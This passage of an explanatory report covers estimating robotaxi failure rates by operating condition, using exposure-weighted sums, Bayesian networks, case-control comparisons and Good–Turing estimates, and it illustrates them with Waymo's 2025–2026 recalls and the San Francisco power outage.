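| Natural failure rate in low sun | Total for all conditions except the untested 1% |
|---|---|
| Half the artificial rate | 0.0033 |
| Equal to the artificial rate | 0.0040 |
| Twice the artificial rate | 0.0055 |
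| Four times the artificial rate | 0.0085 |
| Completely unknown | 0.0025 to 0.0325 |

The operator can also calculate how wrong the test would have to be to change a decision. Suppose the service may run only if its failure rate in these conditions is below 0.006. Low sun would have to cause failures 2.3 times as often as artificial glare for the service to reach that limit. For rain, the factor would be 3.2.

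A correction factor from another condition or system is a poor substitute for a natural sample. The Volkswagen that passed with artificial raindrops failed with real ones, and multiplying a failure rate of zero by any factor still gives zero. When an artificial test produces no failures, the operator should at least use the upper confidence limit on the failure rate instead of zero. If there is no evidence that the artificial effect resembles the real one, the operator should treat the condition as untested.

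### Conditions that occur together

The worked example avoids counting failures twice by putting all rainy trips in one row. The rain failure rate must then be an average over day and night. If the test added rain only to daytime scenes, it can't provide that average.

Suppose a third of the rainy trips happen at night, and the car fails in 3% of those and 1% of the others. Rain then needs two rows:

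0.06 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0015

Rain's contribution rises from 0.0009 to 0.0015, although the share of rainy trips is the same.

The operator may know only that 9% of trips are rainy and 28% are at night. If rain and darkness were independent, 2.5% of trips would have both. Without that assumption, the share could range from 0 to 9%, and rain's contribution to the failure rate could range from 0.0009 to 0.0027. Counting rainy night trips directly in a sample of trips removes this uncertainty.

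Sometimes the categories overlap and nobody can measure the overlap. de Gelder and colleagues point out that the risk for two categories together is the sum of their risks minus the risk in the overlap. The sum is therefore an upper limit, but only if each risk includes the cases in the overlap. Adding a failure rate from daytime rain to one from dry nights could underestimate the total, because neither test covered rain at night.

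With many conditions, the number of combinations becomes too large for a simple table. A *Bayesian network* reduces it by using arrows to show which conditions influence which others. Each condition needs probabilities only for the combinations of conditions that point to it:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π P(Xᵢ | the conditions that point to Xᵢ)

Suppose weather, road surface and light each have three states, and reflections are either present or absent. A full table has 54 combinations and needs 53 separate probabilities. If weather influences road surface and light, and road surface and light influence reflections, the network needs 23: 2 for weather, 6 for road surface, 6 for light and 9 for reflections. It can still represent the tendency of wet roads and poor light to occur together.

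*Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2021) builds a network like this for a car with four lidar sensors on its roof. Experts chose the arrows. Weather affects the road surface and the light, which affect reflections, and all of these can affect whether the software misses an object. *Occlusion*, when something hides part of the object, and *truncation*, when part of it lies outside the sensor's view, can too. The researchers then filled in the probabilities by counting cases in about 20,000 labelled instances.

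They divided the area around the car into 20-by-10-metre rectangles and estimated a separate set of probabilities for each. The software missed more objects far from the car than near it, and more when the objects were mostly hidden.

The data are sparse for this much detail. The area extends 140 metres ahead and behind and 50 metres to each side, and is divided into 140 rectangles with an average of about 140 instances each. Those instances have to cover every combination of conditions that affects detection. Some rectangles with no missed objects were next to others with relatively high miss rates, and the experts asked for more data there.

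Adee and colleagues tested the network by using it to predict, from one condition at a time, whether the software would miss an object, and 72% to 76% of the predictions were correct. That accuracy is weak evidence that the network is useful for estimating a failure rate, because if the software detected 75% of objects, predicting "detected" every time would be correct just as often. For the sum, the network has to predict the correct share of missed objects in each condition, but it doesn't have to predict which objects the software will miss.

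Most of the recordings also come from motorways near Stuttgart, so neither the exposures nor the miss rates would apply to a city centre. Adee and colleagues warn that their accuracy may also be overestimated, because test and training data recorded consecutively in the same places are often very similar.

If engineers add extra examples of a rare condition such as tunnel lighting to the data, the network will overestimate how common tunnels are, so they still have to calculate the share of tunnel driving from the original recordings.

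An analyst can also use a Bayesian network to estimate which conditions were present when an object was missed. Adee and colleagues call this causal inference, but the result also depends on exposure. In the worked example, 15% of known failures happen on clear days because 62% of trips do. To tell whether a condition makes failures more likely, the analyst has to compare its share of failures with its share of trips. Even if its share of failures is higher, that doesn't prove the condition caused them.

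### Calculations for individual inputs

The reliability model by Zhao and colleagues applies the same sum to thousands of tiny regions of possible inputs. Besides points in a square, they tried it on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10):

| Data | Error on ordinary test data | Average failure rate, equal weights | Average failure rate, weighted by the operational profile |
|---|---|---|---|
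| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| Small photographs | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

Weighting had a large effect in two of the three cases. In the square, most errors lie near the boundary between the two categories, where inputs are common, so the weighted rate is 64% higher than the plain average. For digits, the weighted rate is about a third of the plain average.

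The gap in the first row between the ordinary test error (1.80%) and the weighted rate (0.49%) is a reason for caution. If the dataset is a random sample of real use, as the model assumes, both estimate the same quantity and should roughly agree. In a second artificial dataset with sparse data, they differ by a factor of almost ten (8.0% and 0.83%). With dense data, they are much closer (0.79% and 0.52%).

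A likely reason is that, in regions with no data, the model uses the classifier's own labels for several random points and takes the majority label as correct. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a region, the model records hardly any errors there. As Zhao and colleagues state, this method assumes that the classifier does better than random guessing in every region. A city could make the same mistake by using a robotaxi's own output to decide whether the car had missed a pedestrian.

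The reported uncertainty for the points in a square also needs checking. The results list a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper limit of 0.004899, but the model's formula gives an upper limit of about 0.0088 with that variance. The published limit matches the formula if 0.000004 is the standard error instead of the variance. Both limits are well below the ordinary test error.

Images have too many regions to test them all, so Zhao and colleagues compressed each image into 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the most common regions, 170,000 for digits and 23,000 for photographs. At 6.74 seconds per region, testing the photograph regions alone would take about 43 hours on one machine. They gave no variance for the image results.

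They suggest testing regions until the tested ones cover, for example, 99% of expected inputs. The analyst can then assume that the system always fails on the remaining inputs, or that it fails on them at the average rate for the tested regions. Applied to the untested 1% of robotaxi trips, these two assumptions give total failure rates across all trips of 0.0140 and 0.0041, respectively.

In their extended version of the model, Dong and colleagues instead test a random sample of k regions and take a weighted average:

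estimated failure rate = Σ wᵢ rᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the estimated exposure of region i and rᵢ its measured failure rate. This lets the analyst estimate the total without testing every region. But the reported variance includes only the variation from the choice of regions, which assumes that errors in wᵢ and rᵢ are negligible. That would be a poor assumption for the robotaxi, where errors in the failure rates cause 85% of the sampling variance.

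The result is also a rate of wrong classifications per input, not of failed trips. Dong and colleagues connect the two with fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of component failures make the whole system fail.

Some disturbances are too small to have their own row in a table, such as measurement errors in a sensor. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, weight these by how likely they are for each input:

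1. Describe the probable errors in the input as a probability distribution, including how errors in different measurements relate to each other.
2. Draw many altered versions of the input from this distribution.
3. Run the model on all of them and count how often its answer changes.

A prediction's robustness is the share of answers that stay the same. Unlike an average over severity levels, it gives little weight to rare changes.

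Scher and Trügler's most realistic test used a neural network that predicts whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria is above or below 10 km. They call this fog prediction, although the threshold is ten times the usual limit for fog. The network uses ten weather variables from a global dataset with a grid of about 25 km. The dataset includes ten slightly different versions of the weather for each time, and they used the differences to estimate the likely errors.

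Robustness was close to 100% for many of the predictions and at least 50% for all of them, so no prediction was more likely to change than to stay the same under the estimated errors. Robustness doesn't measure how often the predictions were right, because a wrong prediction that never changes also gets 100%.

For a model with two possible answers, a city can still use the method to put bounds on the error rate. If a model is wrong on 2% of undisturbed inputs and realistic disturbances change 1.5% of its answers, its error rate with disturbances is between 0.5% (if every change corrects a mistake) and 3.5% (if every change creates one). Labeling a sample of the changed answers would narrow the range.

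The method relies on an expert's description of the likely errors. Scher and Trügler tested it on two simple datasets, and on one of them, changing the assumption about how the errors were related changed the results. They also say the method works only for inputs with few dimensions. It would suit a model with ten weather variables, but drawing enough realistic variations of a street image with millions of pixels would be impractical.

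### From failures to injuries

A failure rate treats a scratched bumper and an injured passenger alike. de Gelder and colleagues calculate injuries instead, using three quantities from the ISO 26262 standard:

risk = exposure × severity × controllability

Exposure is the number of encounters with a traffic situation per hour. Severity is the probability that an encounter leads to at least a moderate injury if no human driver intervenes. Controllability is the share of that probability that remains when a driver can intervene, so a value of 1 means the driver can't help.

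They applied this to the same cruise control model and the same 63 hours of recordings. A simulated driver took over after a collision warning, with an average reaction time of 0.92 seconds. The probability of injury came from a formula that other researchers had fitted to 1,406 rear-end crashes. The last column below sets controllability to 1, as it would be in a car without a driver:

| Situation | Injuries per million encounters, no driver | Controllability | Injuries per million hours, with driver | Injuries per million hours, no driver |
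|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | 11.2 | 0.025 | 5.7 | 231 |
| Another car cuts in | About 3.7 | Almost 1 | 17.5 | About 18 |
| The car approaches a slower vehicle | 21.2 | 0.000008 | 0.0008 | 98 |

Cut-ins cause the most injuries with driver-assistance systems, because they leave the driver too little time to react, but the fewest with robotaxis. A city therefore can't use risk figures from driver-assistance systems to set priorities for robotaxis.

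The figure for approaching a slower vehicle with a driver is very uncertain because its standard error is almost as large as the estimate. The recordings also come from 20 drivers who repeated one 50-kilometre route in daylight and good weather, so they can't support estimates for driving at night or in rain.

De Gelder and colleagues then repeated the simulations under two difficult conditions. When they limited braking to 3 m/s², as might happen on a slippery road, the risk from a braking car ahead became about 50 times as high. When the driver could see only 60 metres, the risk from slower vehicles rose considerably, but not the risk in the other two situations, because the dangerous vehicle was already within 60 metres.

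These results don't account for how often roads are slippery or visibility is poor. If roads were slippery for 2% of driving time, and cars ahead braked as often and as hard as on dry roads, slippery roads would cause about half of all injuries from braking cars. De Gelder and colleagues caution that assuming this kind of independence is hard to justify. Drivers may brake more gently on ice, or traffic may stop more often, so an operator would need to record braking on slippery roads before using the factor of 50.

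## Checking the estimate against incidents and untested conditions

Once a robotaxi service is running, its operator can compare the predicted number of failures with the number that occur. In the previous section's worked example, the predicted rate was about 0.004 failures per trip in the tested conditions, so 50,000 trips should produce about 200 failures. Suppose the service records 290.

### Predicted and observed failures

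If failures are independent of each other, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. The gap is then:

(290 − 200) / √200 ≈ 6.4 standard deviations

Chance alone would almost never produce such a large gap. A failure rate or a share of trips must be wrong, or the list of conditions is incomplete.

The gap is less conclusive if the calculation includes other sources of error. The prediction has a standard error of 0.0005 per trip, or 25 failures in 50,000 trips, and including it reduces the gap to 3.1 standard deviations. If failures also cluster on a few bad days, with a design effect of 5, the gap shrinks to 2.2 standard deviations. An operator who uses only the Poisson formula will raise too many alarms.

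The total can't show what went wrong. The untested 1% of trips could explain the whole excess, since the estimate allowed for about 700 failures if every one of those trips failed. To find the cause, the operator has to sort the trips and the failures by condition, using the same rules as in the estimate:

| Condition | Predicted trips | Actual trips | Predicted failures | Predicted rate × actual trips | Actual failures |
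|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 31,000 | 29,500 | 31 | 29.5 | 30 |
| Dry night | 12,500 | 12,500 | 50 | 50 | 52 |
| Rain | 4,500 | 6,000 | 45 | 60 | 62 |
| Low sun | 1,500 | 1,500 | 75 | 75 | 118 |
| Untested | 500 | 500 | Unknown | Unknown | 28 |
| Total | 50,000 | 50,000 | 201 + untested | 214.5 + untested | 290 |

Correcting the share of trips in each condition raises the estimate only from 201 to 214.5 failures, mainly because it rained more than expected. The higher failure rate in low sun, 7.9% of trips instead of 5%, adds another 43 failures. The untested conditions add 28.

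The extra rain may reflect a wet year, so the operator should check a long weather record before changing that share. For low sun, the transfer assumption is probably wrong, because the 5% came from artificial glare. But that rate was based on only 20 failures in 400 simulated trips. If the calculation allows for this small sample, the excess of 43 is about 2.3 standard deviations, so real glare may be only slightly worse than artificial glare. Someone has to read the reports on the 28 failures in untested conditions one by one.

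Investigators usually study a failed trip much more closely than an ordinary one. They may notice faint glare that the automatic detector missed and assign the failure to low sun, while hundreds of ordinary trips with the same faint glare stay labeled "clear day". The estimated failure rate in low sun is then too high. The operator can avoid this by mixing failed and ordinary trips together and having people label them without knowing which ones failed.

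A total close to 200 wouldn't prove the estimate was right, because a rate that is too high in rain can cancel out one that is too low at night. Small counts are also weak evidence. Even if an estimate of four crashes is correct, eight or more will happen by chance about one time in 20.

### What incident reports can show

A city authority often has no access to the operator's logs and relies on reports from police, residents, journalists and regulators. These reports can prove that a failure condition occurs in the city, and they give a minimum number of failures. They can't give a failure rate, because they leave out the times when the system handled the same condition without failing.

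By 20 November 2025, Waymo's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, were illegally passing stopped school buses an average of 1.5 times a week during the school year, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. If the fleet met 100 stopped buses a week, it illegally passed 1.5% of them, and if it met 1,000, the rate was 0.15%. Waymo said that software updates had made its cars better than human drivers at this task. Outsiders can't check that claim without knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each met.

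The number of accidents can also rise while the accident rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per million miles fell. If the rate also fell in Los Angeles, the cars' mileage there must have more than tripled.

Incident reports are more likely to cover failures that somebody sees. A bus driver will notice a car that passes the stop sign, but if a robotaxi fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back, the failure may leave no trace outside the operator's logs.

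### Case–control comparisons

An analyst can find out which conditions make failures more likely without classifying every trip. A *case–control comparison* takes the trips with a failure (the cases) and a random sample of trips without one (the controls), and compares how often a condition was present:

odds ratio = (cases with the condition / cases without it) / (controls with it / controls without it)

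In the example, 118 of the 290 failures happened in low sun. Suppose the analyst draws 580 controls and finds low sun in 16 of them. The odds ratio is (118/172) / (16/564), or about 24, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 42. This means the odds of failure are about 24 times as high in low sun. The analyst had to label only 870 trips to get this estimate.

An analyst can't work out a failure rate from an odds ratio without also knowing the total number of trips. In this sample, 118 of the 134 trips in low sun ended in failure, but only because the analyst included every failure and very few ordinary trips. An odds ratio of 24 is compatible with a system that fails in 8% of low-sun trips and with one that fails in 0.08%.

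Low sun often coincides with the rush hour, so heavy traffic may cause part of the effect. The analyst can control for traffic by matching each failure with a control from the same district and hour. With one control per failure, the odds ratio is the number of pairs in which only the failed trip had low sun, divided by the number in which only the control did. If those numbers were 90 and 6, the ratio would be 15. The matched controls don't represent the fleet's trips as a whole, so the analyst can't use them to estimate the fleet's exposure to low sun.

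Comparing crashes of automated cars with crashes of human-driven ones is riskier, because both groups then consist entirely of crashes. Here is an invented example in which both groups drive the same distance, in total and at dawn and dusk:

| | All crashes | Crashes at dawn or dusk | Crashes at other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated cars | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Human drivers | 400 | 40 | 360 |

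The odds ratio for dawn and dusk is (20/80) / (40/360), or 2.25, even though automated cars crash half as often as human drivers at those hours. Their share of crashes at dawn and dusk is high only because they do even better during the rest of the day. Matching the crashes by road type or weather would not make the ratio a measure of relative risk, because the number of miles is still missing. Differences in reporting can distort the ratio further if robotaxi operators report minor scrapes that human drivers settle privately.

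### The Waymo recalls of 2026

Recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, are among the most detailed public reports of robotaxi failures. In 2026, Waymo issued recalls over flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and junctions where officers direct traffic. Stress tests that add fog or blur to camera images wouldn't have revealed any of these problems.

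NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio, Texas. That same day, Waymo restricted driving where fast roads might flood, and its safety board decided on a recall on 24 April.

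The recall has several dates. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo filed it on 30 April. NHTSA's letter to the company, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), gives 1 May, and the published report is dated 6 May. Comparisons of incidents with the weather or the number of trips should use the date of each incident.

The filing covers 3,791 vehicles and gives the "estimated percentage with defect" as 100%. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* called this a 100% defect rate. The figure means that every recalled vehicle had the faulty software. It doesn't measure the share of trips that meet a flood or the share of floods in which the car drives on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), on an earlier recall of 444 Waymo vehicles, also gives 100%, which is normal when all the cars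 run the same software.

Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it provided over half a million trips a week. One known event in a week with 500,000 trips would give a rate of at least two per million trips. This rate mixes units, because the car was empty and its drive may not count as a trip. Calculating the conditional failure rate would also require knowing how many flooded roads the fleet encountered.

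This kind of failure probably happened more than once. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The freeway failures clustered on a few days. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, lists 13 cases of cars entering construction zones. One happened on 11 April and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix, and seven on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area. If the 13 cases were independent, the 95% interval for the expected number over that period would be about 7 to 22, or roughly half to 1.7 times the observed number. Treating the three days as the independent events instead gives a relatively wider interval of 0.6 to 9 days, or a fifth to three times the observed number.

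Waymo started updating the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states.

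On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. They cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes. According to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, on the car news site AutoSpies, the filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury.

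The June update didn't eliminate the problem: there were 11 incidents in those 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The failure rate per closure could have fallen considerably or even risen, because the fleet had probably grown, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the June filing mentions "other events" without giving their number.

To find out, the company or the DMV would have to count how many closures the cars met in each period. Highway agencies plan many closures in advance, so an analyst could compare their schedules with the cars' logged routes.

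The other November recall concerns junctions where officers direct traffic by hand. On 8 May, according to AutoSpies, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

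The rule suggested earlier for police officers covers every junction where an officer signals to vehicles. In this crash, the car obeyed the officer until it lost sight of them, so observers should also record whether anything blocks a waiting car's view of the officer. The car might well have passed a staged test in which the officer stayed in plain view.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

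Operators rarely publish how often their cars encounter a given condition, but Waymo did so after a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars "successfully traversed more than 7,000 dark signals" that day.

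The 7,000 crossings include only successes. Waymo didn't publish the number of failures, so the failure rate is unknown. If cars got stuck at another 70 dark signals, the rate would be about 1%, and if they got stuck at another 700, it would be about 9%. Waymo also didn't say whether a car that waited several minutes before crossing counts as a success.

The figure is of little use for estimating exposure over a whole year. All 7,000 crossings come from one outage, so they count as only one observation for estimating how often traffic lights lose power. Waymo also paused its service as the outage continued, which lowered the number of dark signals in its logs. The power company's records of past outages, combined with a map of the traffic lights on the fleet's routes, would be more useful.

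The failures also affected each other. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others.

The size of an outage matters because a car's chance of getting stuck at a dark signal depends on how many other cars are asking for help. Suppose, for example, that remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute. If 40 arrive each minute, the cars hardly wait. If 90 arrive, the backlog grows by 30 a minute, so after 20 minutes 600 requests are unanswered and a new one waits ten minutes.

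Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked well in smaller outages. A failure rate measured in those outages would have underestimated the problems on 20 December, even if it were based on thousands of crossings. An operator should estimate separate rates for small and large outages and treat each outage, not each crossing, as an independent observation.

### How much is missing from the list

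A test list can easily leave out conditions like floods and hidden police officers. The *Good–Turing formula* estimates how often the system will meet a type of condition that hasn't yet appeared in a sample:

P(next encounter is of a new type) ≈ N₁ / n

The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about N₁/n, where n is the number of encounters in the sample and N₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. If 12 types appear exactly once in 4,000 encounters, this chance is about 12/4,000, or 0.3%.

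This works because the next encounter is almost equivalent to one removed at random from the 4,000. The removed encounter's type is missing from the other 3,999 only if it appeared exactly once in the full sample, which is true of 12 encounters. The next encounter therefore has about a 12 in 4,000 chance of being a type not yet seen.

The uncertainty also depends on N₂, the number of types that appear exactly twice:

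SE ≈ √(N₁ + 2N₂) / n

If N₂ is 5, the standard error is 0.12 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about 0.07% to 0.53%. If the system failed in every new type of condition, which is the worst case, a 0.3% share would add 300 failures per 100,000 encounters. The formula covers only types missing from the sample, so the operator also has to add sampled but untested conditions.

The formula assumes that encounters are independent and that future ones come from the same distribution. A sample from one summer therefore can't be used to estimate how often snow occurs. Clustered encounters cause a less obvious error. If the sample included the San Francisco power cut, dark traffic signals could appear hundreds of times and look common, even though they all came from one day.

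A safer method is to divide the number of types seen on only one day by the total number of days. If 18 types each appear on only one of 200 days, the operator can expect about 0.09 new types per day, or about one every 11 days. This method still assumes that the days are independent.

The result also depends on how finely the analyst defines the types. Splitting "police officer directing traffic" into separate types for rain, darkness and a blocked view creates more types that appear only once, which raises the estimate. With very broad types such as "bad weather", every observed type may appear more than once, and the formula then gives zero. The analyst should therefore fix the definitions before looking at the sample. People need to label the encounters, because the count would otherwise miss any new type that the cars' sensors or software can't recognise.

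### Looking for new failure conditions in recordings

The Good–Turing formula estimates how common new conditions are but doesn't identify them. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, look for them in recordings that surprise an existing model. They start with their Bayesian network from the previous section, which predicts missed objects from conditions such as weather. The method has six steps:

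1. Estimate the network's probabilities from 80% of the data and keep the other 20% for testing.
2. For each object in the test data, look up the probability that the network assigned to what actually happened.
3. Calculate how many of the training objects had an outcome at least as unlikely. If the share is 5% or less, the object counts as surprising.
4. Flag every scene in which more than 5% of the objects are surprising.
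5. Ask experts to look for conditions in those scenes that the network doesn't include.
6. Add a suggested condition to the network, estimate the probabilities again and see whether the number of flagged scenes falls.

The method flagged an average of 3.7% of the test scenes, few enough for experts to examine. Among the scenes flagged for unexpected results on missed objects, experts found a possible new condition in 33 and none in 29. Traffic density and vehicle dimensions came up most often, 20 times each. Eight findings were errors in the reference labels, so some apparent failures may have been labelling mistakes.

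Adee and colleagues then tested three suggested conditions. They also tried removing truncation (objects partly out of view):

| Change to the network | Change in the number of flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Add road context (motorway or city) | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Add vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) | +29.0% | Rejected |
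| Remove truncation | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

The result for city roads is inconclusive because only 863 of about 200,500 data points came from them. Traffic density may not matter for every system, since Salay and colleagues found no such effect in their Karlsruhe recordings.

The experts looked for explanations only in flagged scenes. Dense traffic might be just as common in unflagged scenes, so including some of those as controls would help. The last step partly makes up for this, but it works only for conditions that already have labels. For example, Adee and colleagues couldn't test the effect of cars loaded on trailers because nobody had labelled them.

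They also warn that an unknown third factor could cause both dense traffic and missed objects, and that the network may still be incomplete after many rounds. The method can't discover a condition that never occurs in the recordings. But an operator could apply the same idea to the 28 untested failures in the earlier example, and to failures on clear days, which should be rare according to the estimate.

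### When an estimate expires

An estimate can become outdated even if it was right when the operator made it. Some changes affect how often the system meets a condition, while others affect how often it fails there:

| Change | Effect on exposure | Effect on the conditional failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| New city | Different weather, roads and traffic | The same condition may take a different form |
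| New season | Different shares of rain, fog and low sun | Usually small, but rain may turn to sleet |
| New software version | Changes if the car drives differently | Needs a new measurement |
| New operating restriction | Falls for the restricted condition and rises for others | May fall if the hardest cases disappear |

The two sets of freeway incidents in spring 2026 show the risk of applying one city's estimate to another. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past signs that closed the ramps, while in the Bay Area they drove between the cones that closed a lane. A test that covered only ramp signs could have given a low failure rate for "freeway closures" and missed the problem with cones.

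Software can change before there is enough data to estimate its failure rate precisely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, on the school-bus problem, covers software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, 77 days later. At 1.5 violations a week, only about 16 would occur in that time. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval for the rate would extend about 50% above and below the estimate.

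A fix may not reduce the rate to zero. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had failed to stop its cars from passing school buses, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix. By the 3/n rule, showing that the new version fails at fewer than 0.1% of stopped buses would take about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation. Until then, using the old rate is safer, although log replay can give an early indication of whether the new version does better.

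Restrictions can reduce the number of failures without making the system better at handling the condition. Waymo's interim fix for floods used weather controls and map changes to limit where and when its cars drive. This lowered their exposure to flooded roads, but a car that still reached one could make the same mistake. When Waymo installs a final fix and relaxes the limits, how often its cars encounter flooded roads and how often they fail there will both change, so it will need new estimates of each.

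A restriction also changes the exposure to other conditions. If 10% of a fleet's miles are on freeways and those trips stop, the other conditions' shares of the remaining miles rise by an average of 11%. If the cars make those trips on surface streets instead, the fleet will meet more junctions, pedestrians and school buses. The operator should measure the new mix directly rather than rescale the old one.

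Every estimate should state the city, the months covered, the software version and the restrictions in force. The operator should repeat the comparison of predicted and observed failures whenever any of these changes, and regularly in between. Repeated checks need a stricter threshold for raising an alarm than a single check does. With 12 independent monthly checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.
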